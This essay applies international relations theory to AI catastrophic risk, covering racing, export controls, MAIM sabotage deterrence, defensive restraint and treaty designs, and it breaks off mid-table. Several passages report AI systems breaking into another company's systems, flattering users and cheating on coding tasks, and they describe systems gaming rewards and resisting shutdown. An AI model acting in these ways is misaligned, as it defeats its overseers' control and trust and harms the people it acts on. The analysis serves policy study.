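# How realism, liberal institutionalism and constructivism lead to different strategies for AI catastrophic risk

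## AI catastrophic risk and three theories of how states behave

AI catastrophic risk is the risk that advanced AI causes mass death or permanent loss of human control, through accident, misuse or war between states competing over AI. Much of the writing on it concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Realism, liberal institutionalism and constructivism are the three main schools of international relations (IR), the branch of political science that studies how states deal with one another. The schools start from different assumptions about what states want, and people who reason from them recommend quite different AI strategies: racing ahead, threatening a rival's project, signing treaties that provide for inspections, or changing what governments regard as acceptable conduct.

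Theories of how states behave matter to AI catastrophic risk because the danger would probably spread beyond the country that built the system, for reasons that differ with the route to catastrophe. If the danger stayed inside that country, domestic law might be enough.

### Loss of control, misuse and war

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot stop. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how this could happen. In training, developers reward a system for results that stand in for what people want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Many goals can also produce the same good behaviour during training, so developers may not know which one they have instilled. And a system with almost any goal has a reason to resist being switched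 off, since it could not pursue the goal afterwards.

For years the debate about AI catastrophic risk was mostly about the future. Then, in the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, treated the breach as a warning in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all come together in a real system. People stopped the agents, and the Panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it warns that a local failure could spread across national borders. Software that can copy itself over the internet could spread this way.

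In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which Bengio also chaired, had concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities for such scenarios. It counts only cases where nobody is in control and there is no clear path to regaining it, so the summer's breach does not strictly contradict that conclusion. But the report's evidence stops before December 2025, and its conclusion is much less reassuring after the breach.

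Misuse occurs when someone deliberately does harm with the help of an AI system that follows their instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. It is hard to assess how much the remaining obstacles, such as obtaining materials, still hold such people back. Cyberattacks are better documented. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and state-associated groups already use AI in their operations. National borders do little to contain misuse because some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download. Nobody can recall such a model after its release, and users can remove its safeguards. One permissive country is therefore enough to supply the rest of the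 world, and a pathogen would also spread across borders.

Peace between nuclear-armed great powers depends on each side's ability to strike back after an attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that AI could weaken that ability by revealing where an opponent keeps its weapons, or by letting autonomous weapons knock out command posts very quickly. A state that fears this will keep its forces closer to hair-trigger alert and treat ambiguous signals as the start of an attack, which makes war more likely even if AI never gains these capabilities. Rendall and colleagues add an older worry, preventive war, in which a state attacks because it expects to be weaker later. They are not sure it applies, because China and the United States both have nuclear weapons and it is hard to imagine either bombing the other's data centres over something that looks harmless.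 They think the odds would rise if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

### Two states and a dangerous project

An example makes the basic vocabulary of international relations easier to learn. Two states, A and B, each have a project that could produce superintelligence, and A is about eight months ahead. Engineers in both countries have told their governments that the systems are behaving oddly and that a year's pause for safety work would make a disaster less likely. Should A slow down?

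If state A slows its AI development, nobody can make state B slow down too. International relations scholars call this condition anarchy, meaning that no authority above states can protect them or enforce their agreements. Anarchy in this sense does not imply chaos, and A and B may trade heavily and keep hundreds of treaties. But if B promises to pause and secretly carries on, A cannot turn to a higher authority to make B stop.

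Suppose A carries on, purely to avoid falling behind, and builds a larger data centre under military guard. B can see the data centre but not A's motive, so it speeds up, and A is now less safe than before it started building. This is the security dilemma, in which what one state does to feel safer makes others less safe, so they respond in kind. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, used it to explain how states with compatible aims can still end up in competition and at war. He also argued that the dilemma is milder when defence has the advantage over attack, and when others can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. The second condition seems hard to meet with AI, because the same chips can train a system that patches software and a system that breaks into it.

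Now suppose A and B negotiate a one-year pause. Both would be safer from loss of control, which is an absolute gain, meaning a benefit to a state regardless of how its rival does. But B could spend the year buying chips and hiring engineers, and A might lose its lead. A would then be worse off in relative gains, which measure what a state gains compared with its rival. A government that cares enough about relative gains will reject a deal even if it makes its own people safer.

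If the two did agree, they would have to settle what counts as pausing, who may visit the data centres and where to take complaints. A regime is a set of agreed rules, procedures and organisations that governs one area of relations between states. A norm is looser than a regime and is a shared standard of proper behaviour for states. If governments came to see running an uncontained project as something no respectable state does, A and B might hold back even without inspectors. A taboo is a norm so strong that governments hardly consider breaking it.

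### What each school expects A and B to do

Realists expect A to keep going. The best-known version of their argument is the offensive realism of the American political scientist John Mearsheimer. *Public intellectual and the prison of theory* (Karkour, 2026) sets out its five assumptions: the international system is anarchic, states have the means to attack one another, no state can be certain of another's intentions, survival is each state's primary goal, and states are rational, meaning they think strategically about how to survive. None of these assumptions makes a state greedy, but together they imply that A's safest course is to be much stronger than B, because A cannot know what a future government of B would do with superintelligence. Mearsheimer concludes that great powers fear each other, rely on themselves and pursue as much power as they reasonably can.

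Other realists don't go that far. Kenneth Waltz, from whom Mearsheimer took the assumptions of anarchy and survival, thought the same system pushes states to maintain the existing balance of power. In the example, A wants to win under Mearsheimer's theory, but under Waltz's it only needs to avoid falling behind, so it might accept a pause that preserved its lead.

Liberal institutionalists, like realists, assume anarchy and self-interest, but they disagree with realists about what follows. The Prisoner's Dilemma illustrates the disagreement. Suppose two governments, A and B, each most prefer to race while the other pauses, followed by a joint pause, then a joint race, and finally pausing alone. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, even though both would prefer a joint pause. *International Cooperation Against Existential Risks* (Xiao, 2021) explains that realists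 regard the temptation to cheat as a permanent feature of such bargains. Institutionalists reply that states play the game repeatedly, so A can respond to B's cheating in the next round. A can also tie the pause to something else B wants, such as lower tariffs. A regime helps by providing information about who is complying and by making promises more credible.

The two schools debated this in the 1990s. Mearsheimer (1994) argued in *The False Promise of International Institutions* that institutionalists neglected relative gains, and Keohane and Martin (1995) replied in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*. Both schools remain active, and Mearsheimer's *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (2026) still presents great-power competition as endemic. AI poses an extra difficulty for the institutionalist argument, which depends on states interacting again so that cheating can be punished.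 If a year of cheating could give B a decisive advantage, meaning an AI lead large enough to impose its will on all other states, including nuclear powers, A would never get the chance to retaliate.

Constructivists ask where the governments' preferences came from. Realists and institutionalists take it as given that A would like to race while B pauses. Constructivists think a state's preferences depend on how it sees itself and others, which changes over time. Xiao points out that nineteenth-century great powers often counted colonies as part of their national interest, and few states would today. Relations under anarchy, the absence of a world government, change in the same way. She cites Alexander Wendt, a leading constructivist, who distinguished a Hobbesian culture of anarchy in which states see each other as enemies, a Lockean one in which they are rivals and a Kantian one in which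 they are friends. If A and B are friends, B's data centre may not frighten A at all. Constructivists therefore expect how hard it is to cooperate to depend on identities and norms, and they study the people who try to change them.

That includes people who talk about AI risk. In *Theories of AI and the Necessity of Moving Between Disciplines*, Burton argues that the language of existential threat serves political and commercial purposes, including raising money for new military AI projects. He may well be right, and the danger could still be real. But his point suggests that a warning meant to bring A and B together can also lead each of them to spend more on racing.

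### Two complaints about the schools

Xiao wrote her essay as a doctoral student in IR. Her main complaint is that scholars in her field have paid surprisingly little attention to existential risks, including AI. When they do discuss these risks, they consider the harm to each country but not to humanity as a whole. She also finds the field too focused on states, because companies, laboratories and scientists do not have to defend a national interest and can sometimes cooperate where governments cannot. She would still keep the theories, and she advises people working on these risks to look for measures that require states to give up as little military and economic power as possible, to work on international norms, and to help non-state bodies cooperate.

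The charge of neglect was based on an impression rather than a count of publications, and there were exceptions. The tribute *Nathan Sears* describes a scholar who tried to rebuild neorealism (the branch of realism to which Waltz and Mearsheimer belong) around the possibility of extinction. Still, five years after Xiao, Rendall and colleagues found that IR work on AI dealt overwhelmingly with "narrow" systems, those confined to particular tasks. The complaint about state-centrism also applies to the example above, which treats A and B as single minds. In reality, private firms build most of the leading systems and lobby the governments that are supposed to restrain them.

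Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, object to sorting explanations into rival schools. They prefer to treat power, interests and ideas as sources a researcher can draw on to explain a specific outcome, such as why an agreement took the form it did. All three can contribute to the same agreement. A state might sign a pause because it is strong enough to dictate the terms, because it and its rival both fear an accident, and because its scientists have made reckless development look shameful. This seems the better way to explain events. The schools remain useful for tracing a recommendation back to the assumptions behind it, provided nobody expects each theorist to keep to one school. Karkour notes, for example, that Mearsheimer's public claim that Russia had no ambitions beyond Ukraine fits defensive realism better than his own theory.

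### Why a prediction is not yet advice

If realists are right that B will race whatever it promises, A could respond in at least three ways. It could race harder, threaten to sabotage B's project (as in the proposal known as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM), or fund safety research and share the results to help B build its AI more safely. All three responses are compatible with the same prediction, so choosing between them also requires a value judgement about how large a chance of losing control of AI is worth accepting to avoid losing to B. It also requires facts about AI that no theory of state behaviour contains.

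Mearsheimer calls his theory "mainly descriptive" but also prescriptive, because he thinks it shows states the best way to survive and that they should follow it. These claims are in some tension, since states need the advice only if anarchy does not force them to act as the theory predicts, and in that case the prediction is less secure. Paul Poast, a colleague of Mearsheimer's at Chicago, separates realism as a way of analysing events from realism as a policy position, so that bad advice does not discredit the analysis. Karkour finds this defence too lenient. In his reading, the theory rules out most options in the name of survival and offers little guidance on the rest. On nuclear escalation, for example, Mearsheimer tells leaders that they must understand it and be able to control it, but the theory does not explain how.

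A complete argument therefore needs more premises than people usually state. Realists who oppose a pause assume that A cannot know B's intentions, predict that B would cheat, and recommend that A keep going. But their recommendation also depends on factual premises that need their own evidence, such as that B could hide its cheating and that a cheater could get far enough ahead to dictate terms. The differences between the strategies depend mostly on five factual questions: whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether loss of control endangers everyone, whether outsiders can verify an agreement, how much relative gains matter to states, and whether state interests can change in time.

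Disagreement about such facts can look like disagreement about international politics. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes people who dismiss superintelligence and see an ordinary technological competition that does not warrant coordination on the scale of nuclear non-proliferation. Others expect a catastrophe and want international controls quickly, yet the two camps could agree entirely about how states behave.

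### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theory alone can show only what follows from its assumptions. Formal models do the same more precisely. For example, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can race or pause, and calculates how high the risk of catastrophe must be before pausing becomes a state's best response. It assumes a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of experts. A reader who doubts the experts has no reason to accept the result, but the model still shows which number to argue about.

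Past cases, such as the control of nuclear weapons, can prove that a kind of cooperation is possible and show how governments achieved it. But there are few such cases, and each differs from AI in some way that leaves the comparison open to criticism. Statistical studies can cover many treaties, but states tend to join treaties they already meant to keep, so their compliance may owe little to the treaty. Experiments can isolate a single cause because the researcher decides who receives which information. However, their subjects are rarely heads of government and face few consequences for choosing badly.

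Governments' current actions on AI are the most direct evidence, but also the hardest to interpret. The record covers only a few years, and officials have reasons to misstate their intentions. No government has yet faced exactly A's decision, where superintelligence is within reach and it must decide whether to trust a rival's promise.

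## Realist arguments for racing, deterrence and restraint

All realists assume that under anarchy, a state has to ensure its own survival. In the example, state A fears what B could do with superintelligence if B built it first. Offensive realists therefore argue that A should build it before B does. Balance-of-power realists would prefer that no state be the only one to have it, which leads them to deterrence. Defensive realists want A to avoid steps that frighten B and to make itself hard to hurt, so that it could survive if B built superintelligence first.

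### Racing for primacy

According to offensive realism, a state that wants to survive has reason to race. Because it can never be sure of a rival's intentions, it should gain power whenever the likely benefit outweighs the downside, and it is fully safe only when no rival can threaten it.

Mearsheimer wrote in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that no state was likely to dominate the whole world, mainly because projecting power across oceans is hard. He allowed one exception, for a state that could devastate its rivals without fear of nuclear retaliation. He thought this unlikely, but a decisive advantage in AI would put a state in much the same position. An offensive realist who believes that AI can provide such an advantage has a strong reason to want A to have it first.

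Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024), which is not a work of IR theory but reasons much as realists do. He thought AI might be able to do the work of AI researchers by 2027 and could then make a decade of progress in a year or less, so that a lead of a year or two could become a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear-armed states. Since China could catch up by stealing American models, he wanted the labs to tighten their security drastically, and he expected some kind of government project by 2027 or 2028. He also argued that a long lead would help with safety, because a country two years ahead could use some of that time to fix a system that misbehaves, which it could not stop to do in a close race.

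In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that can match people at most or all cognitive tasks.

The argument for racing does not deal well with the risk of losing control of AI. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes two governments that both know the technology is unsafe but fear the other side's victory more. Only the winner gets the prize, while everyone shares the risk of extinction, so each government takes the risk as a given and races anyway. Governments may well reason this way, but it is strange advice for a state whose first goal is survival, because a risk of extinction is no smaller for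 A when B shares it. Whether A should race depends on how likely the catastrophe is and on whether losing to B would really be fatal. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race defeats its own purpose.

### Denying chips to a rival

A can also extend its lead by slowing B down, and realists have a fairly good case for using export controls on chips to do this. An article from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that works on nuclear strategy, argues that AI is a general-purpose capability, so states compete over the industrial inputs, and a treaty can't count and cap it like a class of weapons. The article also warns that China, which is behind in hardware and in the most advanced models, would gain from an agreement that slowed everyone else while it tried to speed up. Export controls follow the same logic in America's favor,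 by slowing China while the United States keeps advancing.

Chips are the easiest input to withhold. Former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage points out in the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that a handful of firms in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands produce most advanced AI hardware. Software is much harder to keep from a rival because spies can copy it. But Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China might be unable to compete even with the same models as the United States, because it would have less computing power to run them on.

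Denial has drawbacks that realists should recognise. B will see a chip ban as an attempt to keep it weak, which worsens the security dilemma. The ban also gives B more reason to build its own chip industry, and Brundage warns that two separate supply chains would make chips harder to track and leave the two sides with less reason to negotiate. A government can also get around the controls by using data centres in other countries. These problems are no longer hypothetical, because the United States has restricted chip exports to China since 2022.

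### How Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would work

Balance-of-power theory predicts that if one state tries to dominate the others, they will try to stop it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang based a policy on this prediction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former CEO of Google, and Wang was then head of Scale AI, which supplies AI training data.

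*Superintelligence Strategy* rejected a moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it, such as hacking, and because nobody had a reliable way to verify it. Each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret and would do the same. The paper also rejected a bid for monopoly, including the Manhattan Project for AI proposed by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, because China would not wait for it to succeed. Satellites could easily spot the project's compound, which would be vulnerable to attack.

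Their own proposal, MAIM, starts from B's position as A nears superintelligence. B will be at A's mercy if A keeps control of its system, and if A loses control, the system may kill people in B as well. Either way, B is better off if A's project fails, so it has good reason to threaten sabotage and to carry out the threat if A continues. A can make the same threat against B, so neither has much to gain from a bid for dominance.

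Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that an intelligence recursion, meaning AI research and development that runs without human researchers, is especially worth deterring. It could turn a small lead into an enormous one, and people could plausibly lose control because they would supervise very little of the process. They think such projects are easy to disrupt for now, because the data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily and most labs have lax security. Possible responses range from covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical strikes and, in the worst case, wider hostilities.

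The name deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which nuclear powers do not attack each other because the victim could still destroy the attacker. But under MAIM a state acts before its rival's project is complete, rather than retaliating after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They add that MAIM can work even if A never learns who sabotaged its project, because the prospect of losing the project is the deterrent.

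To maintain MAIM, governments would have to tell each other what they would respond to and how, and keep up the spying and cyber capabilities that make the threat of sabotage credible. They would also have to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, avoid fortifying them in ways that look like preparation for a breakout, and open them to some form of inspection. Hendrycks and Khoja hope deterrence will eventually lead to enforceable agreements, because governments seldom accept inspectors without a strong reason, and the fear of sabotage might provide one.

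*Superintelligence Strategy* combines deterrence with nonproliferation and competitiveness. Deterrence can do little about terrorists, who have no large data centres to lose, so the strategy also calls for nonproliferation, which means tracking advanced chips, protecting models from theft and building safeguards against misuse into them. Competitiveness includes making more chips in the United States in case a war cuts off Taiwan. The United States is supposed to stay strong without seeking a monopoly, but a nervous rival may find it hard to tell whether it is seeking one.

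### Could the threat of sabotage work?

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. MIRI would rather prevent the development of superintelligence altogether. For B to deter A, A must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing a red line. B must be able to monitor that line, communicate it clearly and act if A crosses it, and must also be willing to act. The threatened harm must exceed what A hopes to gain, and A must respond to incentives.

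The most obvious difficulty is defining the red line. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while AI research is automated gradually. A can advance in steps so small that none of them seems worth a fight. General progress in programming also makes a model better at AI research, and developers can extend a model's abilities after training in ways they did not foresee. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence often works without an exact line. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem reluctant to test that threshold. Small acts of sabotage by B could also show A what B will not tolerate.

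Ambiguity can deter, but it works best on a state that has much to lose from guessing wrong. Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, point out that a state loses about as much by giving up an AI project as by having it sabotaged. A might as well continue and see whether B acts. To deter A, B has to threaten something beyond the project, which raises the stakes for both.

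B also has to see what A is doing. MIRI thinks that fully automated research might move too fast for a rival to identify it and respond, and that a foreign government would struggle to judge progress that even the developers find hard to predict. The threat of sabotage is also supposed to persuade A to accept inspections, but without inspections B may not know when to make the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to reach superintelligence, and that better monitoring would allow earlier red lines. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. That would be far easier to monitor, but it would turn MAIM into something like the moratorium that *Superintelligence Strategy* rejected, with sabotage to enforce it.

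It is also unclear how much damage sabotage would do. MIRI notes that developers can return to a saved copy of a model, and that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises MIRI's author had seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other without ever stopping AI development. Hendrycks and Khoja don't think sabotage has to stop development, because a state forced to spend heavily on protection has less to spend on research. *Against racing to AGI* also predicts that deterrence would slow AI without halting it permanently, and treats this as an advantage, because in a race each side speeds up in response to the other.

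Critics of MAIM worry most about escalation. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the United States or China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also thinks MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. Nuclear peace held because both sides knew a first strike would fail, whereas MAIM requires both to stay ready to strike first on uncertain intelligence. *Against racing to AGI* adds that if AI projects became very resistant to covert sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They are right that a state might attack a rival's AI projects even without MAIM, but a declared policy of sabotage could make an attack easier to order.

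A might also hide its project by spreading training across many sites, or rush to build superintelligence in the hope of using it to block B's attack. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that protection is slow and expensive, and that a state which insists on it reveals its intentions. This argument is more convincing against hiding than against rushing, since a state close to superintelligence may not care what it reveals.

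Delaney estimates probabilities for this argument, assuming the United States is in the lead. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three gives about 25%, which he treats as the chance of a delay of six months or more. By his definitions, however, the first two steps already produce that delay, and their product is 42%. The 25% is the chance that China causes the delay and the United States then backs down. His estimates, which are personal judgements, also imply a 17% chance that China causes the delay through sabotage or attack and the United States does not back down.

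### Jervis's two variables and the case for restraint

In Waltz's theory, states settle for keeping their position partly because a state that seeks dominance tends to unite others against it. Defensive realists conclude that restraint is often the safer way to survive. Whether it is safer depends partly on two variables that Jervis identified: the balance between offence and defence, and how easily other states can tell the two apart.

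Offence has the advantage when destroying the other side's forces and taking its territory is easier than defending one's own. Jervis asked whether a state must spend more than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack, and whether striking first gives an advantage with the forces both sides already have. Together the two variables give four situations.

| | Defensive and offensive forces look alike | Defensive and offensive forces look different |
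|---|---|---|
| **Offence has the advantage** | Most dangerous: states that only want safety still threaten each other | Peaceful states can show their intentions, but aggressors have an opportunity |
| **Defence has the advantage** | The security dilemma persists, but states can be safe without frightening each other too much | Safest: states can protect themselves and show that they mean no harm |

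AI seems to belong in Jervis's left-hand column. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, writes in the 2025 collection that AI has no equivalent of a missile count. Much of the progress lies in code, data and private computing clusters that outsiders cannot easily assess. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe want to move AI one column to the right. They propose in the same book that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable, for instance by giving it distinct hardware.

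It is harder to settle whether AI favours attack or defence. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats it as favouring attack, as Mazarr notes. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon guesses that AI would favour defence in conventional war, because attackers have to cross open ground, where better surveillance and targeting would expose them. Widespread hacking might also discourage commanders from starting complicated operations by making them less confident of success.

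Charles Glaser, another defensive realist, argued in *Realists as Optimists* (1994) that cooperation can itself be a form of self-help. If state A chooses forces that protect it but are of little use in an attack, state B gains evidence that A does not seek conquest, because a state that did would be reluctant to make the same choice. Arming as much as possible can make A less safe by convincing B that A is aggressive. A still has to be careful, since B might exploit its restraint.

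Mazarr proposes a policy along these lines, in which the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other's progress closely, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and make their societies more resilient. He assumes that superintelligence will come through many small and uneven advances, so neither side will face a single moment when it must act or lose. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also put resilience first. They want the United States to be able to withstand the transition whatever course it takes, and their strategy aims neither to win the race nor to slow it.

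Supporters of MAIM and defensive realists disagree sharply about how well to protect data centres. Mazarr argues that dispersing and hardening facilities removes the temptation to attack them, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja argue that it makes a bid for dominance harder for rivals to stop and so makes panic more likely. Delaney lists forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity among the policies that might suit someone who prefers MAIM to an American race. That would be hard to reconcile with the nonproliferation part of *Superintelligence Strategy*, because if Chinese intelligence can reach a model, other thieves may be able to as well.

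### Would AI end mutual nuclear vulnerability?

Racing and MAIM both assume that a lead in AI might let one state dominate the others. Fearon thinks this is unlikely because nuclear weapons let a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Before nuclear weapons, the stronger side usually won a contest between great powers. Fearon compares such contests today to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the outcome can hold out against a stronger opponent.

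To escape this condition, A would have to destroy B's nuclear forces in a first strike or build a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would succeed only if thousands of uncertain steps all went right, and A could never test the whole operation. B could meanwhile add decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. If A built a missile shield, B would look for other ways to deliver its weapons. Fearon allows that an AI able to control people's minds would change everything, but he sees little point in planning around powers with no limits.

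Fearon's argument applies to superintelligence as well as more modest AI, and it is a strong argument against the idea that one state could be confident of disarming another. Hendrycks and Khoja would reply that the advantage lies in inventing and fielding new weapons faster than anyone can respond, more than in any particular weapon. Fearon answers that new weapons still require factories, training and thousands of decisions by organisations. This seems right for a lead of a few months, but it is less secure if AI also learns to run the factories. Fearon also says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten people on their own initiative, so his argument does not rule out loss of control.

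Even a false belief in a decisive advantage could start a war. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, argues that stability depends more on what leaders expect AI to do than on what it can do. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 because its leaders found the alternative intolerable, and Chinese leaders might react similarly if they believed they faced a decisive defeat. Mueller does not think war is inevitable, because China might prefer to let the Americans go first and then copy them, and leaders know that a war between great powers would be ruinous. Smaller and more ambiguous attacks are harder to deter. He advises the leading country not to exaggerate the military potential of AGI, although AI companies seeking investors have a strong incentive to exaggerate it.

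Mazarr finds little sign so far that either government expects a sudden, decisive defeat. Most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which using AI across the economy matters as much as having the best model. If so, loud claims about decisive advantage could help create the fear that makes preventive war attractive.

### Is a faster race safer?

Kreps argues that a fast race to AGI could be safer than a slow one. She thinks the main danger is the long period before AGI, when states don't know what their rivals can do and assume the worst. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to repeated crises between the United States and the Soviet Union. Faster progress would shorten the period before AGI. AGI might then help governments predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

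Her argument requires racing governments to see each other's test results, scale of training and other signs of progress, though not the designs themselves. She admits that a state that reveals more than its rival may put itself at a disadvantage. That reason for secrecy grows stronger the harder the two states race, so the fast race she recommends may lead them to hide the progress that her argument requires them to see.

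Brundage thinks competition is already making developers careless. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a policy in 2025 that allowed them to relax safeguards if competitors did. Companies had sometimes held models back for many months before release, but by 2025 external testing typically lasted a few days to a few weeks. More mature safety procedures could explain some of the change, but Brundage argues that companies should then also have been catching more known problems before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and coding systems cheated on their assigned tasks.

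These examples concern companies competing for customers, and a government project might be more careful or much less so. But they have been observed, whereas the stabilising AGI that Kreps describes does not yet exist. Kreps also placed full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected computers to do almost all economically valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Progress in 2026 has been closer to Brundage's forecast. The period of ambiguity Kreps describes may therefore be short, but governments will also have less time to arrange the transparency she wants.

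### The premises behind each strategy

The argument for racing depends most on the assumption that a lead in AI would give A a decisive advantage over B. If that lead cannot overcome B's nuclear weapons, A is risking catastrophe for more ordinary economic and military gains. The argument also assumes that A can control its system, perhaps by using part of its lead to work on safety, and that B will not manage to steal the models or stop the project. Advocates of racing usually assume as well that A could not verify whether B had paused. If it could, a mutual pause might preserve A's lead at much lower risk.

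Supporters of MAIM share the belief in decisive advantage, but their argument doesn't depend on it if governments are frightened enough of loss of control. It is harder for them to show that MAIM would work in practice, because B has to see A's progress in time and set it back by a useful amount, and A has to give way instead of retaliating. Relative gains also matter a great deal, because a state that did not mind falling behind would have less reason to threaten anyone.

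The defensive realist argument depends on power shifting slowly enough for states to adapt, and on A being able to protect itself without threatening B. Defensive realists can put less weight on relative gains, since A can tolerate a richer or more advanced B as long as B cannot conquer or coerce it. Loss of control is harder for them to deal with, because hardened data centres and promises not to attack would make war less likely but would not slow a dangerous project in either country. If the engineers in A and B are right that a year's pause would make a disaster less likely, a defensive realist has good reason to want one, and will need a way to check that B is keeping to it.

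## Institutionalist arguments for treaties and inspection

Liberal institutionalists agree with realists that A would be foolish to accept B's promise to pause without verification. But they think the two governments can create an organisation that shows each what the other is doing, which would give A some reason to rely on the promise. The political scientist Robert Keohane set out the standard form of this argument in *After Hegemony* (1984), a book about why self-interested states build international regimes and stay in them.

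### Why self-interested states build regimes

Keohane built on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluting factory and its neighbours could bargain their way to an efficient outcome without a regulator, as long as the law made clear who was liable, both sides were fully informed and bargaining cost nothing. None of these conditions holds in world politics, so states often miss agreements that would leave all of them better off. A regime cannot force states to cooperate, but it can bring them closer to meeting these conditions. Keohane did not assume that states want the same things. If they did, each could do as it liked and they would have nothing to negotiate.

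A regime makes bargaining easier because states agree on rules and procedures once and then amend them, instead of starting again with each dispute. This matters for AI because a technical limit can be out of date within a year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty, written for MIRI, that would halt work on superintelligence. The head of the treaty's technical body could change a limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after thirty days unless a council, initially consisting of the United States and China, approved it.

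Regimes also supply information. Without inspections, A cannot tell whether B has really paused and will probably assume it hasn't, so B gains little by being honest. Keohane compared this to the market for used cars, where buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones offer too little for the good ones, and their owners decide not to sell. Inspections would expose cheating, but they would also help B show that it had kept its word.

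States can also use a regime to link issues. B might accept inspectors in its data centres in return for chips it cannot make itself. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out that an AI agreement involves many separate choices, such as which stage of development to regulate, how certain the inspectors must be and how quickly the rules take effect. They think this makes it more likely that some combination will suit everyone, though it also gives governments more to disagree about.

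Finally, a government that breaks one agreement will find it harder to get others, and regimes make violations more visible. This reputation mechanism is the one of Keohane's that applies least well to AI, because if B expects cheating to give it a decisive advantage, it has little reason to care whether anyone will sign a treaty with it afterwards.

Keohane developed his theory to explain economic cooperation among rich market economies, most of them American allies. The United States had helped set up their regimes when it dominated the world economy, and he argued that these regimes could outlast its dominance because a regime is easier to keep than to create. *After Hegemony* gives less reason for confidence about AI, where there is hardly any regime to keep and the United States and China would have to create one as rivals, on a subject that both connect with military power.

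### Four designs for an AI regime

MIRI's halt is one of several designs. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that superintelligence projects would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not use civilian nuclear programmes to make weapons. The same year, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that an international body certify whole countries. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a joint laboratory, the Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution allowed to develop the most advanced AI.

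| Design | What it restricts | Who inspects | What happens to violators | How it treats holdouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MIRI's halt** | Large training runs, unmonitored chip clusters and research towards superintelligence | A joint technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors | Sanctions, then disruption of the project | No chips or chip-making equipment, and disruption if they pursue superintelligence |
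| **Inspectorate like the IAEA** | Whatever its members agree to put under inspection | International inspectors | A report to its board, then to the UN Security Council | Little power over them |
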